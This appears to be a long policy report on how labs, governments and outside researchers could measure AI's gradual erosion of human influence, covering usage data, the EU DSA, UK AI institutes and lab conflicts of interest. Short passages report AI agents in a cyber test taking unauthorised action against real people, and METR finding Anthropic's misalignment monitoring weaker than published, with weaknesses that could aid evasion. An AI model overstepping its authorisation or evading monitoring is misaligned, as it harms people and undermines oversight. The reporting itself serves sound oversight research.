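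Users' habits also varied across the 19 countries with enough data. In countries whose governments scored higher on an index of readiness for AI, users more often tried to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used it directly (−0.46). Data from 19 countries isn't enough to establish why, but the pattern gives some support to Jedlička's expectation that AI will affect countries differently.

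All these figures depend on Claude's ratings, which the group checked only lightly. For each question, the group compared a small Claude model's answers with human labels on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement started at 56%, and the group rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100% on the same ten. This is a sensible way to find bad wording, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that was wrong a quarter of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts.

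The results on friction, meaning anything that slowed users down, call for even more caution. Shao and colleagues found friction in about half of the conversations and report that users tried to fix it in 79% of those. The 79% comes from open-ended clusters that the group labelled by hand. Anthropic advises against using such clusters to measure how common something is, because a second run on the same data would produce different clusters.

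At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still listed the other two studies as unfinished. In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed, but the data can't show whether the users' feelings or Claude's behaviour came first. METR is comparing how long coding tasks took to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. So far, newer models appear to save more time, and in a separate check Claude's estimates correlated with the times developers took. Neither study is about human influence, though METR's bears on how soon AI could replace programmers.

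### Why questions misfired

Questions that had worked on WildChat sometimes produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. The wording of a question matters a great deal because Claude answers even when a conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might answer that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers sitting down. Questions about harm are worse, because asking Claude to name the problem in each conversation will produce a problem for every one. Claude can then exaggerate, describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice".

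A researcher can catch such mistakes in WildChat by reading the conversations. But a question tuned on conversations about writing stories may never have been tested on one about a tax return, and with Claude's data nobody can read the underlying conversations to see what went wrong. The usual remedy is to allow the answer "not applicable" and keep rewording the question. Anthropic's researchers do this many times over several weeks. Outsiders could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review before they saw it.

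A lab can also check its classifiers against records that outsiders lack. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic compared a model's descriptions of Claude Code sessions against automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code.

These precautions made the pilot slow by an AI lab's standards, and it took a lot of staff time. Lawyers, privacy staff and researchers had to review work from three groups, and people read the clusters one by one. Anthropic is now asking researchers what they would want to study, but it hasn't decided how many projects it can support, so a university historian or a small nonprofit without contacts at the company can't plan research that depends on its data.

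### Why the sample size matters

A sample of 250,000 conversations is plenty for measuring common behaviour, but it is small for rare behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* used about 1.5 million conversations and found severe action distortion, the handover of many decisions, in roughly 1 in 6,000. Suppose the rate was the same in the pilot's Claude.ai conversations. This is an assumption, since they came from later months and people may have been using other models. The expected numbers of cases are then:

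- 250,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 42
- 1,500,000 ÷ 6,000 = 250

Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, which is between 6 and 7 cases (about 15%) for a count of 42 and about 16 cases (6%) for a count of 250. Suppose the true rate rose by 30% in a year and researchers repeated the study. The smaller sample would go from 42 cases to about 54, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The larger sample would go from 250 cases to 325, which chance would produce less than one time in 500. Researchers could therefore easily miss a serious rise with the smaller sample.

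Dividing the 42 cases among the nine subject areas that Shao and colleagues used would leave fewer than five in each, on average. Anthropic Insights also drops any cluster with too few users or conversations, and the higher minimum planned after the Imperial audit will remove more clusters. The higher minimum protects people's privacy, but it will also make it harder to study the users in the most trouble.

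Moderate action distortion, by contrast, is common enough to track over time. At a rate of 1 in 113, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 2,200 cases. An outside group could therefore do useful work with the pilot's sample size if Anthropic let it repeat the same questions every year, but each group has had only one run so far.

### Donated conversations and surveys

People can also give researchers their own records, which is known as data donation. This works for chatbots because several let users download their history, and European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Donors could supply conversations from several companies' chatbots over several years. Researchers could also ask donors what they had wanted from the conversations and what they did next.

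Researchers who can read individual records can also run checks that aggregate data doesn't allow. In an exploratory analysis of work with coding agents, METR (2026) calculated each person's daily time savings and checked 100 messages from its most advanced user to confirm that a human had typed them.

People who donate their conversations may not be typical users, and they may delete the conversations they are ashamed of, which are likely to include many of the most relevant ones. Even if donors resembled other users, a thousand of them with 250 conversations each would provide only about 42 severe cases, at a rate of 1 in 6,000. An employee usually has no right to hand over an employer's records, so donation is better suited to studying private life than work.

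The spread of AI also makes it harder for studies to recruit representative volunteers. When METR tried to repeat an experiment comparing programmers working with and without AI, more programmers declined to take part than before because they did not want to work without it. METR (2026) concluded that this probably made its estimate of the speed-up from AI too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Research on dependence on AI will tend to lose the most dependent people in the same way.

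Surveys can reach people who are missing from any single lab's data, including those who don't use AI. Labs also run large surveys, such as one in which nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users told Anthropic how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. An outside group could ask civil servants or company managers how often they overrule an AI recommendation, one of the signs Boudreaux suggested. It would need a random sample, which is harder to get than a large number of willing users.

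However, people's own accounts of such matters are unreliable. An official who approves everything the system recommends may sincerely report that she makes the decisions. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in May 2026 and found that the company's survey about its use of models provided little evidence on the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people estimate these effects badly.

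### Access by law

All the arrangements above need someone's consent, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, can compel a company to share data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so nobody has yet used them to study ChatGPT.

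The Act gives researchers two rights to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that researchers vetted by regulators can request data under Article 40(4) to study "systemic risks" or how well a company is reducing them. A regulator decides on each request. OpenAI could ask for changes to protect trade secrets, but not because it would prefer a different research question. Article 40(12) is open to other researchers, including those at nonprofits, but covers only data publicly accessible on the service. It will probably yield little, since most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

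It is unclear whether this applies to the chatbot. ChatGPT, which the Commission calls a hybrid service, qualified because it can search the web, but many conversations never use that function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* reports that Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped to draft the Act, fears the strictest duties will not cover the chatbot's own risks. Researchers who want transcripts of people asking ChatGPT how to run their lives may therefore have to win a legal argument to get them.

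Access also depends on the subject of the research. The Act's systemic risks include harm to elections, civic discourse, fundamental rights and mental well-being. A study of whether ChatGPT steers people's political opinions fits easily. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A study of workers losing their leverage would be much harder to fit in, although Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on that loss.

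### Who decides inside an organisation

None of these sources shows who makes the decisions in a firm or government. The pilot left out business accounts. WildChat and donated records come mostly from individuals, and the DSA covers services to the public. Even a complete record of a ministry's conversations with a chatbot would include the chatbot's drafts but not what the minister did with them.

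Outside researchers have come closest to getting the data they need in METR's investigation of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. Both figures are very uncertain.

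METR found that human researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. An index of human influence needs observations like these, made by outsiders who could compare what staff told them with internal records. But they cover one unusual company over eleven weeks, and saying that humans are "in control" is less precise than counting who can approve or stop a project.

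The public also has to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern if one wants AI progress to slow down. In the usage pilot, by contrast, Anthropic altered or removed clusters covering only a few percent of conversations. Review rights can remove much more of the evidence from a study of the company than from a study of chatbot users.

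To find out whether people in an organisation still make its decisions, a researcher would need to know what the AI recommended, who saw the recommendation, how long they spent on it and whether they changed anything. A ministry or company keeps these records in its own systems, if it keeps them at all, so for most organisations an AI lab could not supply them even if it were willing.

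## Do governments have the capacity to do this research?

Governments hold much of the evidence that AI labs lack. They run ministries that are adopting AI, collect tax and employment records for the whole economy, and can pass laws that require companies to share data. So far Britain, which has gone further than most countries, has put much more effort into testing AI models for dangerous capabilities than into using such records to study human influence.

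### Records that only the state holds

British employers send payroll figures to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, every time they pay their staff, so the government can follow staff numbers and pay at almost every employer in the country month by month. In June 2026 the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the AI Economics Institute, which wants to use such records (UK government, *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, 2026). Its chair, Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, hopes to link what companies and AI labs know about AI use with tax records and HMRC's register of businesses (Head Topics, *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*).

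Suppose an insurer reports that it began settling claims with AI in March. Payroll records would show whether its staff numbers and wages then fell, and the business register would identify similar insurers for comparison. Neither an AI lab nor a university could do this alone. But British payroll records don't list occupations, so they wouldn't show whether any lost jobs were in claims handling. The institute also has LinkedIn data, which may help. More than 20 large companies have promised to share information under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), but they do so voluntarily and in aggregate, and companies that have cut many jobs have little reason to volunteer. The government has so far committed only to exploring which HMRC data researchers could use.

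The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) lists the institute's research questions, including how AI changes the split of income between workers and owners of capital, how it affects market concentration, and what could happen to public finances. These questions cover the economic half of Kulveit and colleagues' argument well. A forecast of public finances could show how soon the state might stop depending on taxes on wages. The list doesn't include the resulting political question of whether a government in that position would still listen to its citizens.

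The Economics Institute also depends on AI labs' willingness to share data. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement promising to share insights about AI use in Britain, but it doesn't commit them to providing any particular data. Johnson says that no lab has refused a request so far. If one did, the UK Statistics Authority might be able to compel it. Since 2017 the authority has had the power to require data from all but small businesses for official statistics, but it is doubtful whether that power covers records that an American parent company keeps abroad.

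Governments can study their own use of AI without anyone's permission. A minister, unlike an outside researcher, could order a department to log what its AI systems recommend and what officials do with the recommendations. But the British government has been slow even to list the systems it uses. Central government departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly affects decisions about the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January of that year.

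### The AI Security Institute's agenda

The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's main centre of expertise on advanced AI. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two are the closest to gradual disempowerment.

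Societal Resilience covers risks that emerge as AI spreads and interacts with economic and social structures. The agenda's examples include widespread overreliance on AI, markets made unstable by interacting agents, and changes in the labour market that threaten economic stability. It prioritises sectors where people may encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to. Research on gradual disempowerment would fit within this scope.

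Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* narrowed the team's focus to four priorities: overreliance in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The labour market became one of several other subjects the team was interested in monitoring. The team had chosen serious harms that current or near-term AI could cause and that it thought it could feasibly track and reduce. Like nonprofits' demand for tractable projects, these criteria favour problems where failure is visible.

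The team worries that overreliance on AI to run power grids or supply chains could lead to accidents and widespread breakdowns. Kulveit and colleagues have a different concern, which would remain even if the grid never failed. Engineers who can shut down a power station have leverage over a government, and they lose it when AI runs the station reliably without them.

Human Influence covers persuasion, deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle steering of people's thoughts. The institute mostly studies these in experiments with individual users. It warns that such effects could erode people's autonomy and, at scale, allow someone to manipulate large groups. The research is valuable for understanding situational disempowerment, though little of it applies to people who think clearly but have lost their bargaining power.

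The AI Security Institute explained in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it studies societal impacts closely tied to advances in AI capability, as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Gradual disempowerment is a very diffuse effect. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the AI Security Institute and is now at the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit, has a similar concern. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he pointed out that small gaps don't look like a problem until they accumulate, and that the result could be a gradual loss of visibility and control.

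As of 26 October 2026, none of the institute's blog posts mentioned gradual disempowerment in its title. Neither its agenda nor the Economics Institute's prospectus includes a historical study of how groups lost power, a model of when elections stop constraining a government, or an index of citizens' influence.

### Tracking what AI agents can do

The institute's most relevant measurement is of the tools that AI agents use. A tool is a function that lets a language model do something beyond producing text, such as searching a database or sending an email. Many developers build tools to an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and publish them in bundles known as MCP servers. Because these servers are public, Stein (2026) could study them in *How are AI agents used?* without asking an AI lab for data.

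Stein, who works at the institute and at Oxford, collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates and used a language model to discard entries that were not real servers, which left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or transferring money. Stein also found monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

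The main results run from November 2024 or January 2025 to February 2026.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with help from AI | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

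Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. The shift towards action came mainly from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

This trend is a useful early indicator because AI has to be able to act before it can replace people in an organisation, but it doesn't show that anyone has handed over a decision to AI. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how its users configure it. For example, the same email tool can work with or without a person approving each message. Stein also describes the risk that agents could replace human operators and exclude people from participating, but says such structural risks are still mostly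 theoretical.

The download figures are also an imperfect measure of use. They count installations, and a programmer who sets up ten virtual machines may install the same server ten times. They leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections in products such as Claude.ai. Stein thinks the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with one tool for reading pages and nine for clicking and typing would therefore count as 90% action, even if the agent only read pages. Some of the rise in action tools could come from the popularity of such servers.

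The classifications are fairly reliable for the main finding. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Smaller inconsistencies remain, such as the starting share of action tools, which is 27% in the study but 24% in the AI Security Institute's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*

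The method leaves out private tools, which probably include many of those that ministries and banks use for their most important work. It will also become less informative, because a tool that controls a browser, unlike one that books flights, could be used for almost anything, and future agents may write their own tools without publishing them.

Stein used no state records or legal powers, so a university group could have done the same study. The government provided an audience that had a use for the results. The work was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, and included a trial of tracking agents' payments for Britain's financial authorities. Regulators could use an early sign of automated payments to decide which firms to question.

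### Emotional dependence, persuasion and elections

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also includes a survey of 2,028 people whose characteristics matched the British census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% who did so daily. The daily figure represents about 81 people, so chance could easily move it by almost a percentage point.

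The survey would be a good baseline if the institute repeated it every year, but it can't show whether the users were worse off. For more evidence of dependence, the researchers looked at a forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service. During an outage, hourly posts rose to more than 30 times their usual number, and many users described anxiety or disrupted sleep. But people who post on such a forum are probably more attached to their companions than most users.

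The institute's work on politics deals more directly with influence. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who researched political issues with AI gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the web, and both groups became less likely to believe false claims.

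This result is reassuring about ordinary use, but models can also be made to persuade. In another set of experiments, the institute's researchers measured people's political attitudes before and after conversations with different models. Larger models changed attitudes more, and training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The same techniques tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A company or government that controls a popular assistant could therefore make it more persuasive to increase its own influence, even if the assistant's claims became less accurate. The experiments can't test Kulveit's concern about AI's slower influence through culture.

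### Who received the grants

The institute also pays for outside research. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, published in April 2025, the AI Security Institute announced 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each. More than 300 groups had applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice.

Judging by their titles and the institute's descriptions, four of the 20 projects bear fairly directly on whether people keep their skills and their place in decisions:

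- Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin are studying the risks of AI in local government decision-making.
- King's College London and two companies are studying how automation affects operators' skills.
- Queen Mary University of London is developing training on AI risks for union workers.
- Ulster University is studying the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.

Two others concern disinformation and the reliability of what people read. Most of the rest deal with technical or sector-specific safety, such as AI in telecom networks, hospitals and autonomous vehicles. None appears to examine how losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture might reinforce one another.

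Even so, the four projects could receive up to £800,000 between them, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for ACS in 2025. The union project is especially relevant because workers who understand how their employer uses AI can bargain over it more effectively. But the institute called these seed grants and expected results within 12 months, too little time to follow a council or a court as it adopts AI. The whole programme could cost at most £4 million, whereas the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from the government and its partners by February 2026.

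### From Safety to Security

When Rishi Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute, he promised research on every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He insisted that its work "won't change", but his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office.

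In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, warned that a range of harms to society might now go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised a turn towards military and national security uses. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, anticipated such concerns, saying it had focused on security from the start. His claim has some support, since the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had justified a public body partly on the grounds that only governments have the secret knowledge needed for some national security tests.

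The AI Security Institute continued to research society after changing its name. Its Societal Resilience programme began after the change, in 2025. Its blog published one post labelled "Human Influence" before the change and four in the twenty months after it. Gradual disempowerment was not an established area of the institute's work before the change.

The institute's emphasis has nevertheless moved towards security recently. After a post on 8 June 2026 about whether AI systems admit to being AI, the next 18 posts on its blog were about cyberattacks, biology, model behaviour, testing and partnerships. The blog is an incomplete record of its research. The institute also had urgent reasons for this focus, since AI agents in one of its own cyber tests that summer took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Urgent work like this can displace research on slower dangers when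 one body is responsible for both.

A security framing also directs staff's attention to criminals, hostile states and misbehaving AI systems. In the hammer maker's story, everyone obeys the law and the AI works as intended, so a security team has nothing to detect.

### Other public bodies

Few other governments have spent as much as Britain's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has roughly a ninth of its British counterpart's budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would double this, and that its sponsor thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

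| Body | Resources | Main task | Closest work to gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Testing models and researching safeguards | Agent tools, persuasion, emotional use |
| UK AI Economics Institute | £23 million added in October 2026 | Measuring AI's economic effects | Labour's share of income (planned) |
| US CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing models and developing standards | Ways to classify agent tools |
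| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose AI | Rules on harmful manipulation |
| ARIA | £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme | Funding ambitious research | Mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour |

Stein has already built on CAISI's work by adapting its division of tools into perception, reasoning and action. A NIST page on classifying tools also proposes sorting them by how much they can do without a user's intervention and whether their actions are reversible. These distinctions would help anyone following RAND's advice that NIST should measure AI's role in decisive coalitions.

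The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five bodies. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and demand documents from the companies that build them. The EU's code of practice for these companies singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code must therefore assess whether its model could manipulate people at scale, but the four risks do not include the displacement of workers or officials.

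ARIA, the British funding agency where Nora Ammann worked when she co-wrote the 2025 paper, has more freedom from ministers than the Security Institute, because Parliament designed it to fund risky research without ministers choosing the projects. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. Such proofs would help keep AI under control, but a system proven to obey a ministry could still leave citizens without influence over that ministry.

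Governments also cooperate on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It treats risks to human autonomy as a distinct subject. The experts found early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust a system's output without checking it. They also noted that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness. This evidence is about individuals, and the report deals with jobs separately. Covering autonomy may still help researchers, because officials in many countries read the report.

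### Staff, speed and independence

Money is not the AI Security Institute's main constraint. The Institute says it receives £66 million a year, has priority access to public supercomputers and has recruited leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million to test AI systems and develop technical standards. The same Budget gave the Economics Institute a further £23 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Neither announcement mentions research on political influence.

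The institute has also worked faster than people expect of government. Stein collected the last download figures on 1 March 2026 and published the study that month. The American centre has had more trouble recruiting. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

Access to AI companies is less certain than these resources suggest. The Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by October the institute was testing the latest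 models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An index that relied on usage data from the same companies could lose a year of readings in a similar dispute.

According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called dependence on foreign AI a question of "democratic power" and argued that if the state can't control the technology, the people it represents can't either. That is true, but state control is not enough to give the public control if the state no longer needs them.

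Both British institutes sit inside government departments, so ministers can change their priorities, as Kyle did in 2025. The Economics Institute's questions must follow the government's policy priorities, and it will publish only "selected analysis". One of its parent departments wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, according to DSIT's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. If the institute found that adoption was weakening workers' influence, it might tell ministers without publishing the finding.

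National statistical agencies are better protected. Britain's Office for National Statistics belongs to an authority that answers to Parliament, and its statisticians decide what to publish and when. Such agencies also have experience repeating the same measurement for decades, which universities and nonprofits struggle to fund. The US Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses about their use of AI since 2023.

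But statistical agencies have problems too. In 2023, so few people answered Britain's main labour survey that the Office for National Statistics temporarily stopped publishing the survey's headline estimates, at a time when economists needed reliable figures on AI and jobs. Legal protection can also fail, as it did in August 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau reported weak job growth.

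## What conflicts of interest does each home bring?

Every kind of organisation that could house this research stands to gain or lose from its findings. Suppose an AI lab could learn from its records whether law firms that use its chatbot stop hiring junior lawyers. The lab might never run the study, or it might release only an average for all occupations, which would hide the change in law firms. It might publish everything but present a 10% fall in hiring as proof that 90% of junior posts are safe. Or the economist who proposed the study might tire of arguing for it and leave, and the lab might replace her with someone who prefers other topics. Even if nobody lies, a stake in the findings can affect which questions researchers ask, which data the organisation releases, how it frames the results, and who stays in the job.

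In medicine, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that manufacturer-funded drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for research on AI and society, so the evidence there consists mostly of individual cases.

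### What AI labs choose to study

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published research on flattery, loneliness, critical thinking and the tasks people delegate to AI. None of them seems to have published a comparable study of how competition pushes their customers to cut staff, or of how much their own lobbying shapes the law. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends much more on competition and political power than on flattery.

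Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. Chat records show what one person asked for but contain little about why a firm's rivals automated. A lab can also retrain a model that flatters people, as Anthropic did, but it has no similar way to change how a market behaves.

Those reasons don't apply to a lab's own power, since the lab knows more than any outsider about its prices, contracts and meetings with officials. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a campaign group that treats most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A study of what such spending achieves would be directly relevant to gradual disempowerment, but OpenAI seems very unlikely to commission one.

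Anthropic has taken some steps towards studying itself. The Anthropic Institute's agenda covers who should be able to slow AI research, though it is still a list of questions. The company also allowed a measurement of how fast its own development was accelerating, but an outside group, METR, carried it out.

### The economists who left OpenAI

In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew more cautious about publishing unwelcome findings, such as evidence of lost jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

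OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji as its first chief economist, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish on such subjects, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

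The allegation rests largely on anonymous sources, and the coverage doesn't identify a finding that OpenAI buried. Kwon's message is stronger evidence because OpenAI's management wrote it. A researcher could reasonably take it to mean that they shouldn't publish on a problem until the company has a solution. That would severely restrict work on gradual disempowerment, which nobody knows how to solve yet.

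The team's reporting line is also a concern. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. An economist who works for the person in charge of the company's reputation can tell which results will be welcome without an explicit order.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained when he left in October 2024 that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, because the company had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output from different angles. Any famous company would face that pressure, even if its managers wanted to publish bad news.

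### Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led the work on *Who's in Charge?*, announced on 9 February 2026 that it was his last day at Anthropic, where he had worked since 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reports that he said he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that he wanted to write and to study poetry.

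In the passage that drew the most attention, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society more broadly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* read this as a suggestion that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles.

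Sharma named no study that Anthropic had suppressed and no decision he objected to, and Futurism called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he mentioned a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity". The description fits *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic allowed him to publish and then summarised on its website.

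His resignation is therefore poor evidence of censorship, but it shows that a lab's research can depend on who stays. One of the study's two authors at Anthropic left less than two months after they collected its main sample. Anthropic still has the data and the classifiers, but repeating the measurement every year also requires someone who wants to do it.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned, in October 2026, and described himself as joining a parade of former colleagues. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes him as arguing that rules will not work unless the companies' culture changes. If the most worried people keep leaving, a lab's research will become more comfortable for its managers, even if the managers never block a paper.

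### What Anthropic withheld and what it disclosed

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and keeps fuller versions for internal use. METR reviewed the August 2026 report twice and could compare the published version with what the company knew.

The October review covered the danger that models might act against their developers' wishes when the stakes are high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be more dangerous. They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving them out, since describing a monitoring system's weaknesses helps anyone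 who wants to evade it, but the omission still gave public readers too favourable a picture.

In the second review, in November, the public and private versions framed the same estimate differently. The public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

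Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but one sounds reassuring and the other sounds like a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

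Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he cited both commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping others to speed up. Both reasons apply to the same information, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety had been its only concern.

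Yet Anthropic has also published much that embarrasses it. The August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse and adds that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

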